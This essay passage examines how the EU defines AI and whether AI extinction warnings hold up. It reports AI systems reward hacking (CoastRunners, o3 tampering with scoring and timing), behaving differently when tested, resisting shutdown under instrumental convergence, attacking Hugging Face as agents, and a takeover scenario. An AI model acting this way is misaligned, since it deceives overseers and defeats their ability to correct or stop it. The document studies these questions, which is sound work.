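| Chess program that searches ahead and scores positions with hand-written rules | No | Doesn't need to learn from data |
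| Spam filter trained on labelled emails | Yes | Supervised learning |
| LLM | Yes | Self-supervised learning, used to generate content |

The trouble is that the first and third programs can be the same program. A simple way to build a spam filter is logistic regression:

P(spam) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*ₙ*x*ₙ))

Each *x* counts how often a word such as "lottery" appears in the email. Training on labelled emails sets the weights *b*, so that suspicious words raise the probability. The guidelines list a trained spam filter as an example of AI, but they place logistic regression among the traditional methods outside the definition. They also exclude any system whose performance a basic statistical rule could match, even if the system technically uses machine learning. So whether a program counts as AI may depend on how well a simpler one would perform.

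The line is no clearer for chess programs. The Commission lists search methods and expert systems among AI techniques, and counts early medical expert systems built from doctors' knowledge as AI. Yet it excludes a chess program that searches using experts' rules, and later mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how they differ. Stockfish, the leading chess program, now scores positions with a small neural network, so the current version would probably count as AI while older versions, which also searched ahead, would not.

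Under the guidelines, many years of use is one sign that a system does only basic data processing, a criterion similar to the idea in Tesler's joke.

The arbitrariness matters less than it might, because the Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. Most obligations depend on what a system is for, but they apply only if the system counts as AI. Assessing a person's creditworthiness is a high-risk use, so a bank that scores applicants with a neural network has extensive duties. A bank using logistic regression could argue that it has none, even though being refused a loan affects the applicant in the same way. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle which systems count as AI.

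### Rules based on use, computation and revenue

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already covers a rejected loan applicant without using the term "artificial intelligence". It restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they have legal or similarly serious effects. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that the restriction applies to a credit agency's score if lenders rely on it heavily, and the judges didn't have to decide whether the agency's formula was intelligent.

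For the most powerful models, lawmakers have turned to quantities. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of the number is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × words of training text

where parameters are the network's adjustable numbers and "words" include fragments of words. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion words of training text needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 17 trillion words it needs about 1.02 × 10²⁵ and goes over.

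This line is arbitrary too, since nothing important changes between 15 and 17 trillion, but a company can tell in advance which side it will be on. The greater weakness is that computation is only a rough guide to ability. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its V3 model in December 2024. V3 activates 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion words, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a third of the threshold, yet V3 competed with the best models of its day.

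California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers developers of AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and reserves its heaviest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. The revenue test exempts small companies from those duties, which partly answers the suspicion that large firms want regulation to burden their rivals.

Both laws apply their thresholds to what they have already called AI models, so they still depend partly on the word. But the thresholds determine nearly all of each law's scope, because no spreadsheet will ever come near them. Siegel is right that "AI" is a poor way to decide whom a law covers. A legislature can still put the word in the title and use something measurable to set the scope.

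### Replacement words

In March 2022 the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law gave up "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "machine learning" altogether. Its director, Emily Tucker (2022), in *Artifice and Intelligence*, wrote that the terms obscure how products work and encourage people to defer to them. The centre adopted four rules:

- Describe the technology and how it works as specifically as possible.
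- Point out where corporate or government secrecy prevents people from understanding it.
- Name the companies that make and spread it.
- Attribute actions to the people who build and use the technology, never to the technology itself.

Instead of writing that states use AI to verify the identities of people claiming unemployment benefits, the centre would write that states contract with a company called ID.me, which uses Amazon's face-matching software, Rekognition. This is better because it tells readers who is responsible, which Bender also wants, and whom to complain to. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) likewise argues for plain operational language on the grounds that human-like terms draw attention away from developers and institutions.

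The rules work best for describing a single product and are less helpful when a writer needs a general word. Tucker also cites research by the FrameWorks Institute, which found that people think of predictive algorithms as a kind of divination. The researchers asked about "predictive algorithms", so avoiding "AI" doesn't necessarily remove the mystique.

Other people have proposed general replacements. "Machine learning" is well established among specialists, but Tucker objects that it sounds like something a computer does on its own and suggests "machine training" instead. "Automation" prompts people to ask what is being automated and for whom, but it is broad enough to include dishwashers. In 2019 Stefano Quintarelli, an Italian internet entrepreneur and former member of parliament, proposed "Systematic Approaches to Learning Algorithms and Machine Inferences", or SALAMI, so that questions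 like "Will SALAMI have emotions?" would sound silly. Like McDermott's G0034, it works well as a joke about an existing name but is not much use as a replacement.

None of these has displaced "AI". The Associated Press tells journalists not to attribute human characteristics to the systems, but its stylebook entry on artificial intelligence keeps the term and notes the debate over it. Bender was still asking scientists to stop describing their statistical modelling as AI in *Calling All Mad Scientists* (2025). In *A New Year’s Resolution for Everyone* (2026), written for the privacy group EPIC, Williams and Tobin-Miyaji criticize the habit of calling everything "AI" but use "generative AI" themselves. Georgetown's own interim president also used that term in February 2026 when he announced that the university would give everyone access to Google's Gemini, according to The Georgetown Voice's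 *Georgetown to offer generative AI tools to students, faculty* (2026).

Critics of the industry might not like the results if they succeeded in replacing "artificial intelligence" with a more modest name. In Langer and colleagues' experiment, the name "sophisticated statistical model" made the technology sound less capable. But it also made people more willing to let the technology judge a worker's phone calls, which was the use that had worried them most.

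## What the extinction warnings claim

The second criticism is that extinction warnings are hype. The people who issue these warnings disagree about how likely the danger is and how soon it might arrive, but most of them rely on some version of this argument:

1. Developers may build AI systems that do better than people at most tasks, including planning, persuasion and writing software.
2. Training may give these systems aims that nobody intended.
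3. Whatever the aim, it is usually useful for a system to keep running and gain resources.
4. People may be unable to correct such a system or switch it off.
5. A system that nobody can stop may kill everyone, either because people could interfere with its aim or because it uses up things they need to live.

The first four premises would be enough for people to lose control permanently. Extinction requires the fifth as well.

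In this argument, a system has an aim if it consistently chooses actions that lead to a particular result, as a chess program chooses moves that lead to checkmate. The system doesn't have to be conscious or feel desire.

### Intelligence and aims

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. He called this the orthogonality thesis. It implies that a machine clever enough to outwit everyone would not necessarily be wise enough to leave them alone. His examples include a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, and one whose only final goal is to calculate more digits of pi.

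Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allows that an intelligent agent's goal might be irrational in some deeper sense. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays, and who would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest ache on Wednesday. Bostrom takes no position on whether this man is irrational, because the man could still be an excellent planner. Some people think that moral truths exist and that anyone who fully understands them will act on them. Bostrom similarly replies that a machine could plan superbly and still lack whatever it takes to understand those truths.

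In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis by pointing to particular designs. One is AIXI, a theoretical agent whose design does not favour a humane goal over a pointless one.

These arguments show only that a very intelligent system could have a terrible goal. Bostrom says in a footnote that it might still be hard to give a superintelligent system any particular goal, good or bad. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014) stresses that Bostrom, in his later book, says only that a superintelligent AI "could be" programmed with stable, overriding goals. Whether unintended goals are likely depends on how training works.

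A small experiment shows how training an AI can go wrong. In 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners and rewarded it for scoring points rather than for finishing the race. The program found a lagoon where it could steer the boat in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat kept catching fire and crashing into other boats, but the program outscored human players by about 20% on average.

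OpenAI had rewarded the wrong thing, but a program may also learn the wrong goal when it is rewarded for the right thing. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program on CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the character often ran past it to the end. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward throughout training, so the rewards did not favor learning one over the other.

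Neither program could hurt anyone, and a developer who noticed these mistakes could easily fix them. The two examples support the premise that training can produce unintended aims, but they don't show how often this will happen in much more capable systems.

### Why most aims favour staying on

The instrumental convergence thesis is that machines with many different final goals would have reason to take the same intermediate steps, just as people with very different ambitions all find money useful.

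Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that a chess-playing robot that chooses actions for their effect on its future games has a reason to resist being switched off, because it could then play no more chess. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, said it would also break into other machines to copy itself and steal resources, behaving "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

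Suppose the robot's only goal is to win games, and its operator is about to switch it off. In the time left, it could win five more games or spend that time trying to disable the switch. The attempt has a 1% chance of success, but success would allow 10,000 more wins.

- Comply: 5 wins
- Resist: 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 expected wins

Resisting is better by this calculation, even though it will almost certainly fail. But the answer changes if the robot counts only the games it can win before the operator reaches the switch, or if its designers make obeying the switch worth more than 95 wins. The thesis therefore applies to goals that extend into the future, and Omohundro says the tendencies he describes will appear "unless explicitly counteracted".

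Bostrom lists five things that would help with a wide range of goals: survival, keeping the same final goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Giving a machine a modest goal doesn't necessarily limit the resources it would use. A machine built to make exactly 32 paperclips could always use more resources to check that it had really made 32, as long as nothing else was worth more to it.

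He avoids Omohundro's word "drives" because it suggests an urge. Nobody has a drive to file a tax return, but most people file one because not filing would interfere with their other plans. He also gives exceptions. For example, a machine might change its own goals so that others would trust it to keep a bargain, and one with equally powerful rivals might gain nothing by trying to expand.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of the thesis in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Suppose, for example, that an agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If we pick its goal at random, each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, so staying on is better for nine goals out of ten. The theorem concerns agents that always choose the best action. Developers don't pick goals at random, however, and critics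 of the warnings emphasize this difference.

### From Turing to Yudkowsky

Alan Turing was warning about a machine takeover before the field of AI had a name. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, he reasoned that thinking machines wouldn't die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes Turing's conclusion: "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control".

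Turing was less alarmed than that sounds. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another 1951 remark, in which Turing supposed that people might keep the machines subservient by turning off the power "at strategic moments". Even then, he thought, we would feel greatly humbled as a species. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic*, he considered the prospect "remote" but "not astronomically remote", and expected it within a thousand years if it came at all.

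Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, worried that a machine that works faster than people can follow may do its damage before they know they should switch it off. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) pointed out that programs for playing checkers could already beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of learning. He gave the example of an automated factory that follows its owner's instruction to make as many bottles as possible. The owner goes bankrupt because he learns too late that the factory should have stopped production six months earlier.

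Wiener applied the same reasoning to war. If the rules for winning a war game don't match a country's real interests, a machine that learns from the game might win on points but sacrifice the country's survival. He concluded that we must give machines "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, added the idea of runaway self-improvement. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how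 to keep it under control". People often leave out this condition when they quote Good, as the collection of his quotations at organism.earth does.

The same collection includes his forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive in the twentieth century. The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. In 1998 he wrote that he suspected the word "survival" should be replaced with "extinction", according to James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* (2013).

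Omohundro and Bostrom then made the general argument about goals, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) combined it with Good's intelligence explosion. A system that improved quickly enough might gain a decisive advantage before anyone could correct it. Its good behaviour beforehand would not prove that it was safe. In his 2012 paper, Bostrom had already described a machine that cooperates with people while cooperation yields more digits of pi, and stops cooperating when destroying them would yield more.

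In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell blamed his own field's practice of giving machines a fixed objective to pursue as well as possible. He proposed building machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from how people behave. If someone reached for the off switch, such a machine would have evidence that it was doing something wrong, and therefore a reason to let them press it.

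Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are much more pessimistic in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers train neural networks without understanding what results. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more offspring, but it produced people who invented contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a similar gap between what training rewards and what a superintelligent system would pursue, and they want governments to ban the development of such systems.

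Some of these authors had more to gain from attention than others:

| Author | Position at the time | What the author had to sell |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1951 | University of Manchester | No AI product |
| Wiener, 1960 | Professor at MIT | Books on cybernetics |
| Good, mid-1960s | Oxford and the Atlas Computer Laboratory | No AI product |
| Omohundro, 2008 | Founder of Self-Aware Systems | His firm's work on self-improving AI |
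| Bostrom, 2014 | Director of an Oxford institute | A book, and an institute that relied on donors |
| Russell, 2019 | Professor at Berkeley | A book, and a research centre that relied on grants |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Founder and president of a charity, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | A book, and a charity that relied on donors |

Selling books and raising donations can give people a reason to exaggerate. Bostrom's book was a best-seller (Khatchadourian, 2015, *The Doomsday Invention*, The New Yorker). But the main steps of the argument were in print by 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so those companies can't have invented it to advertise their products, though they may have found it useful since.

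### How strong the claims are

Yudkowsky and Soares make the strongest claim. They think everyone will almost certainly die if anyone builds a superintelligent system with anything like current methods, but they don't think building one is inevitable.

Many others claim only that there is a serious chance of extinction. In a 2014 article that IEEE Spectrum quotes, Stephen Hawking, Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and "might also be the last".

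The best-known extinction warning is the one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023, which put the risk from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Besides Hinton and Russell, the signatories included Bill Gates, the philosophers David Chalmers and Daniel Dennett, and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whose companies were selling AI systems, also signed.

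The statement gives no probability, date or mechanism, and proposes no policy, so people who disagreed about all of these could sign it. It is good evidence that many prominent researchers took the danger seriously, but it contains no argument that the danger is real.

If someone gives each of the five steps in the argument a 50% chance, assuming that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is about 3%. At 99% for each step, it is about 95%. Believing that extinction is nearly certain therefore requires near-certainty about every step, but someone with serious doubts about all five can still conclude that there is a 3% chance of everyone dying.

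A third group warns about losing control without necessarily predicting extinction. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which companies and governments hand over work and decisions to AI because it is cheaper or better, until people have little influence over their own institutions. This could happen without any system resisting shutdown, so objections to instrumental convergence don't fully answer this warning.

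*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also uses the term "loss of control". The countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley commissioned the series, and more than 100 experts, led by Bengio, had full discretion over the content. The contributors include Hinton and Russell, but also the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, who are sceptical of extinction warnings.

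Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* summarizes the report's section on loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. The relevant abilities include evading oversight and carrying out long-term plans. According to Computer Weekly, the experts concluded that AI systems could not yet cause a loss of control, and that there was too little evidence to say when or how they might. In the first edition, published in January 2025, opinions on its likelihood ranged from implausible to likely.

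That is a much weaker claim than Yudkowsky and Soares make, and it isn't an endorsement of their argument. But it also doesn't support the view that the danger is imaginary. The assessment of current systems dates from February 2026.

### What evidence could settle

The orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses are mainly conceptual. People can challenge them by finding a mistake in the reasoning or by showing that the definitions don't fit real systems. Showing that one chatbot behaves well can't refute the claim that a badly behaved one is possible.

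Researchers can test existing AI systems to learn how capable they are, what aims they acquire in training and whether they resist correction. However, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* notes that some models can distinguish a test from real use and behave differently. A good result from such a model is weaker evidence of how it will behave after release.

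Nobody has built a system far more capable than people, so no present evidence can settle whether people could correct one or whether it would kill them. Bostrom's cooperative machine makes the problem worse, because a dangerous system might behave as well as a safe one until it no longer needed to, and we couldn't tell them apart by a clean record. This weakens reassurance based on good behaviour, but it is also a problem for the warnings, because a theory that can explain away every good result is hard to refute.

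Researchers can get some evidence by deliberately giving a model a bad aim and seeing whether anyone finds it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained a language model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that succeeded could examine the network and its training data, while the team that failed could only send the model messages and read its replies. However, the fourth premise describes a model trying to outwit people far less capable than itself, and this experiment did not test that.

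## Technical arguments that the warnings are overblown

Critics of the extinction warnings need to refute only one step in the argument. On technical grounds, some argue that developers are not on course to build machines that outperform people at most tasks. Others accept that such machines could be built but deny that they would have aims of their own, escape correction or be able to kill everyone.

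### Labelled data

Siegel's argument starts from the fact that supervised learning needs labelled examples. People can label photographs, and translators have in effect labelled huge numbers of texts by translating them. But nobody has labelled examples of "talking like a person", and Siegel thought the task was too vague for a computer to solve anyway. He concluded that machines were not heading towards general ability.

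Dubhashi and Lappin (2017), in *AI Dangers*, had made a more careful version of this argument. They pointed out that nearly all recent advances depended on labelled data and concerned narrow tasks, while most of the world's data had no labels. They correctly called learning without labels a major open challenge, whereas Siegel treated it as a permanent barrier.

Next-word prediction doesn't need hand-labeled data, because each word in a text serves as the label for the words before it. It is less obvious why predicting words should teach a network anything except which words go together. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander recalls a question that GPT-2 and GPT-3 couldn't answer: if someone puts two trophies on a table and adds another, how many are there? Suppose a network has learned only that a number from zero to nine comes next, and gives each a probability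 of 0.1. Its penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave the correct word, or about 2.3. A network that gives "three" a probability of 0.9 has a penalty of about 0.1. Memorizing sentences doesn't help much, because people write about so many combinations of objects and numbers. Changes that make the network add correctly lower the penalty, so training tends to keep them.

A network trained only to predict text learns to write what people would write, including their mistakes. Developers therefore add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program scores the results. If a model attempts a programming exercise eight times and passes the tests twice, a simple version of one common method scores each success 1 and each failure 0, then subtracts the average, 0.25. The training program makes the steps in the two successful attempts more likely, with a weight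 of +0.75 each, and the steps in the six failures less likely, with a weight of −0.25 each. Nobody has to write out a correct solution. But if all eight attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing, so it has to succeed occasionally by itself.

These methods have taken LLMs far beyond what Siegel thought possible. Hackenburg and colleagues report in the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. In software, the testing group METR estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, succeeded half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person 3.5 minutes. For the version of Claude Mythos Preview that METR tested in March 2026, that task length was at least 16 hours.

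Progress in mathematics was even faster. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and then solved the last one still unsolved by any AI. The two sets differ somewhat, and OpenAI funded the benchmark and has had access to many of its problems, but neither fact could plausibly explain most of the rise.

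Siegel's premise has held up better than his conclusion. He was right that a training program needs a way to recognize improvement, and that computers need precisely defined problems. Developers replaced the vague problem of talking like a person with the precise one of predicting the next word, and solving the second problem solved much of the first. They also still use labels, in the form of example answers and human ratings.

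His premise also suggests that progress should be slowest where answers are hard to check. A program can test code in seconds, but it may take ten years to find out whether a company's strategy was wise. Checking matters even in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, and thezvi, in *AI #189*, reports solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems. Many of the manuscripts include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step, but OpenAI says the others could contain errors. Alexander writes that an OpenAI model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026) reports that the work built on results by two mathematicians and had not been peer reviewed, and that the Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved.

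### A stupid superintelligence

Siegel also mocks the idea that a machine ordered to make as many rubber chickens as possible would build an industry that can make 40 trillion of them and wipe out humanity as a side effect. He says a "really really stupid superintelligence" "sounds like a contradiction."

The psychologist Steven Pinker has a similar objection. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), he traces his scepticism to his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, where he argued that a machine brilliant enough to take over the world could also work out what people meant by a request.

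LLMs usually interpret vague requests sensibly. One asked to obtain as many of some product as possible would be more likely to ask about the budget than to plan a catastrophe. This is a good objection to stories in which the machine misunderstands its instructions, but Bostrom's argument doesn't require a misunderstanding. A system could understand what its instructions were meant to achieve and still pursue something else, just as a tax lawyer can know what a law was meant to achieve and still use a loophole because the client pays for a lower tax bill.

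METR found something similar in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one test, OpenAI's o3 was supposed to write a fast program, but it found and returned the answer that the scoring software had already calculated, and interfered with the timing. When METR asked whether this kind of behaviour matched the user's intentions, o3 answered no ten times out of ten. It could describe what the user wanted, but its training had rewarded high scores.

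A system can therefore be very capable and still have a terrible aim. The objection still removes one reason for pessimism, because it is easier to make a system do what people mean if it can already recognize what they mean. No program could recognize this when Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014.

### Whether a fixed function can have goals

In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour rejects talk of a machine's aims altogether. He argues that an LLM is "just a fixed function" that runs when someone uses it, with no more internal goals than a thermostat and nothing that actively persists over time. Researchers may describe it as having goals because this predicts its behaviour, a practice the philosopher Daniel Dennett called taking the "intentional stance". But Seymour says such a goal is only a regularity that observers have noticed. He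 argues that it is illegitimate to treat this regularity, as the warnings do, as a real cause that can generate further goals, such as self-preservation.

He is right about the network. Its numbers normally stay fixed after release, so the same text produces the same probabilities for the next word. An agent, however, is a network in a loop:

command = f(record)
new record = record + command + result

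Although the function f doesn't change, a plan that the agent writes in the record on Monday can affect its commands on Friday. The claim of "no active persistence" is therefore correct only for the network, not for the agent.

The comparison with a thermostat also leaves out how many ways a system has to reach a result. A thermostat turns on the heater when someone opens a window, but it has no other way to warm the room if someone unplugs the heater. An agent that gets an error message can look for another tool, write a new program or ask a person for help. We can predict that blocking one route may not stop the agent without deciding whether it really wants anything.

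Researchers can also test whether a goal inside a network affects what the network does. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Ulisse Mini and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that had learned to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. The researchers identified eleven channels, or groups of numbers inside the network, that tracked where the cheese was. They could partly redirect the mouse to other squares by changing those numbers. The network was a fixed function and presumably not conscious, but it contained a representation of its target that affected its behavior.

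The same experiment gives Seymour some support, because the network pursued different targets in different circumstances. A collection of such habits is less worrying than a single aim that a system pursues everywhere.

A November 2026 essay in The Hinternet makes a related complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares, who say that whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win is "between you and your dictionary". The essay replies that the answer matters for prediction, and that much of their argument makes sense only if machines come to have real intentions.

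This argument has some merit. Stockfish will defend its king against any attack on the board, but it won't try to stop its opponent from unplugging the computer, whereas a person who badly wanted to win might. But that is because Stockfish can only choose chess moves and only evaluates chess positions. Making it conscious wouldn't give it a way to guard the plug. A program could be a problem without being conscious if it had access to the building's locks and a reason to use them.

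The reply that goal-directed behaviour is enough therefore succeeds, but the people issuing warnings must still show that AI systems will have aims that extend over long periods and beyond the tasks they were trained on. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* notes that Yudkowsky and Soares barely defend the premise that nobody can soon build a superintelligent system without giving it the power to develop and pursue long-term goals. A system that answered questions brilliantly but pursued no such goals might be much safer. However, developers have a commercial reason to build the other kind, since customers will pay for an agent that can finish a week's work without supervision.

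### Catching faults and switching off

Siegel's argument relies on operators taking a faulty system offline and fixing it. *Artificial Intelligence: Think Again*, a viewpoint in Communications of the ACM, treats runaway machines as an ordinary design problem. HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, kills its crew to avoid being switched off, and the article attributes this to designers who gave it the wrong priorities. It recommends certification tests, like crash tests for cars, and a "safe mode" that a system enters when it detects conditions it wasn't designed for.

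*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical paper by Torben Swoboda and colleagues, reconstructs three objections that critics often make in the media. The "checkpoints for intervention" argument is that, as AI develops, people will have many opportunities to step in before a catastrophe. The "argument from human frailty" is that the danger comes from people rather than machines. The third objection is that the warnings distract from present harms.

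The number of checks matters less than whether they fail for the same reason. Suppose a developer runs ten checks, and each has an independent 50% chance of catching a dangerous fault. The chance that all ten miss it is about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that the faulty system recognizes checks and behaves well during them, all ten would then fail together, and the overall chance of missing the fault rises to about 10%. Ten more checks of the same kind would hardly change that.

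People also have to notice the fault, be able to act and be willing to accept the consequences. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew the update in under two hours, but some customers needed days to recover because staff had to repair many of the machines by hand, even though no software was resisting them.

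The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face supports both sides. Singal writes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that OpenAI did not notice the attack until Hugging Face told it, so the company's own checks failed. But once OpenAI knew, it contained the agents.

Siegel's confidence is reasonable for systems that people understand, monitor and can do without. But it assumes the falsity of the warnings' fourth premise, which is about systems that people can't do without or that can outwit the people monitoring them. The argument from human frailty has a similar gap. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) says the agents' handlers encouraged their behaviour and stopped paying attention. Even if they did, careless handlers make a dangerous system more dangerous, and a safety case that depends on everyone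 being careful is weak.

### Slow adoption and the limits of intelligence

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives the most developed alternative to the warnings. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people remained in control. It distinguishes inventing new methods from developing products, and both from the much slower process of people adopting the products and organizations reorganizing to use them. Factories, for example, gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came roughly forty years later, after owners redesigned buildings and production lines around electricity.

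In their view, adoption is slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. They also note that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it was used in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If organizations require a system to work well in minor jobs before they give it important ones, they should discover early if it pursues its instructions destructively.

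Their other main argument is that intelligence is different from power, the ability to change the world. People are powerful mainly because of their tools and institutions, not because their brains have improved since the Stone Age, and they can use AI to become more powerful still. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* similarly criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for defining intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world. Because this definition combines understanding with acting, it makes any sufficiently intelligent system an agent that shapes the world, which is what they were supposed to prove.

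Pinker adds, in the passage Alexander quotes, that knowledge about the world comes only from observation and experiment. Nobody can work out how a new drug will affect the liver just by thinking. This limits how quickly a superintelligent system could develop new technology, though it could probably choose better experiments and learn more from each.

Critics of *AI as Normal Technology* answer that adoption can bypass institutions. A hospital may take years to approve an AI system, but a doctor can open a chatbot today. An AI company can also use a new model in its own research before releasing it, so the applications that matter most for the warnings need hardly any adoption. The delays also protect people only if organizations keep insisting on evidence, and a company may stop doing so if it believes its competitors are about to overtake it.

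Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues' results cast some doubt on that prediction. Donating to charity isn't quite acting against one's interests, since many donors are glad they gave, but it is closer to that than what most persuasion experiments test.

They have since narrowed the dispute in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025), written with members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change. They agreed that sufficiently advanced AGI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. Their disagreement with the warnings is therefore largely about whether and when such systems will arrive, and slow adoption is only indirect evidence on that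 question.

### From a hostile machine to extinction

In September 2026, Gary Marcus responded to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic and was warning that AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) doesn't accept that machines are trying to take over, or that they are superintelligent yet. Even if both were true and nobody could unplug them, he says, someone would still have to explain how they would annihilate the whole species. He considers Yudkowsky and Soares's account the best attempt so far, but finds it weak. He also thinks the people who imagine a war between machines and humans know nothing about how wars work.

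Killing everyone is much harder than killing a great many people. RAND researchers led by Michael Vermeer examined nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate. The Los Angeles Times quotes them as concluding that extinction "cannot be ruled out" but that anyone attempting it would have to overcome "significant constraints". A hostile AI would also have to keep running afterwards, with no people left to operate power stations or replace broken chips. According to Lawfare, one question Yudkowsky and Soares leave open is whether a hostile AI would succeed.

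Some writers have described in detail how AI could cause human extinction. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, which Alexander co-wrote, a superintelligent system first builds factories and solar panels across the prairies and icecaps. It then secretly infects almost everyone with biological weapons, triggers them with a chemical spray and hunts down the survivors with drones. The factories would take care of maintenance. But each added detail is another thing that has to go right for the machine, so a vivid scenario shows only that extinction is conceivable. According to Pinker, Alexander puts the probability of extinction from AI between one in five and one in three.

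Yudkowsky and Soares think it is a mistake to ask how AI would defeat people. You can be confident that Stockfish will beat you at chess without predicting its moves, because if you could predict them, you would play as well as it does. But chess players start with equal armies, and a grandmaster who starts with an extra queen will normally beat Stockfish. In a conflict with machines, people would start out owning nearly everything, including the power supply, so the analogy works only if the machines have already gained a lot of resources. That could happen if people hand over factories, laboratories and weapons because it is profitable.

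Marcus's objection is strong against confident predictions of extinction by 2030, but weaker against the claim that extinction has a modest probability over several decades. Even so, he warned in October 2026 that AI would lead to deaths, and he called for more regulation (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*). Computer scientist Cal Newport likewise expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" in the near future (*superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*).

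### Whether current methods will stall

LeCun has long argued that LLMs are a dead end, and in September 2026 he still called them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He thinks a system needs an internal model of the physical world that it can use to predict the results of its actions and plan ahead. He left Meta to start a company that is trying to build such a system.

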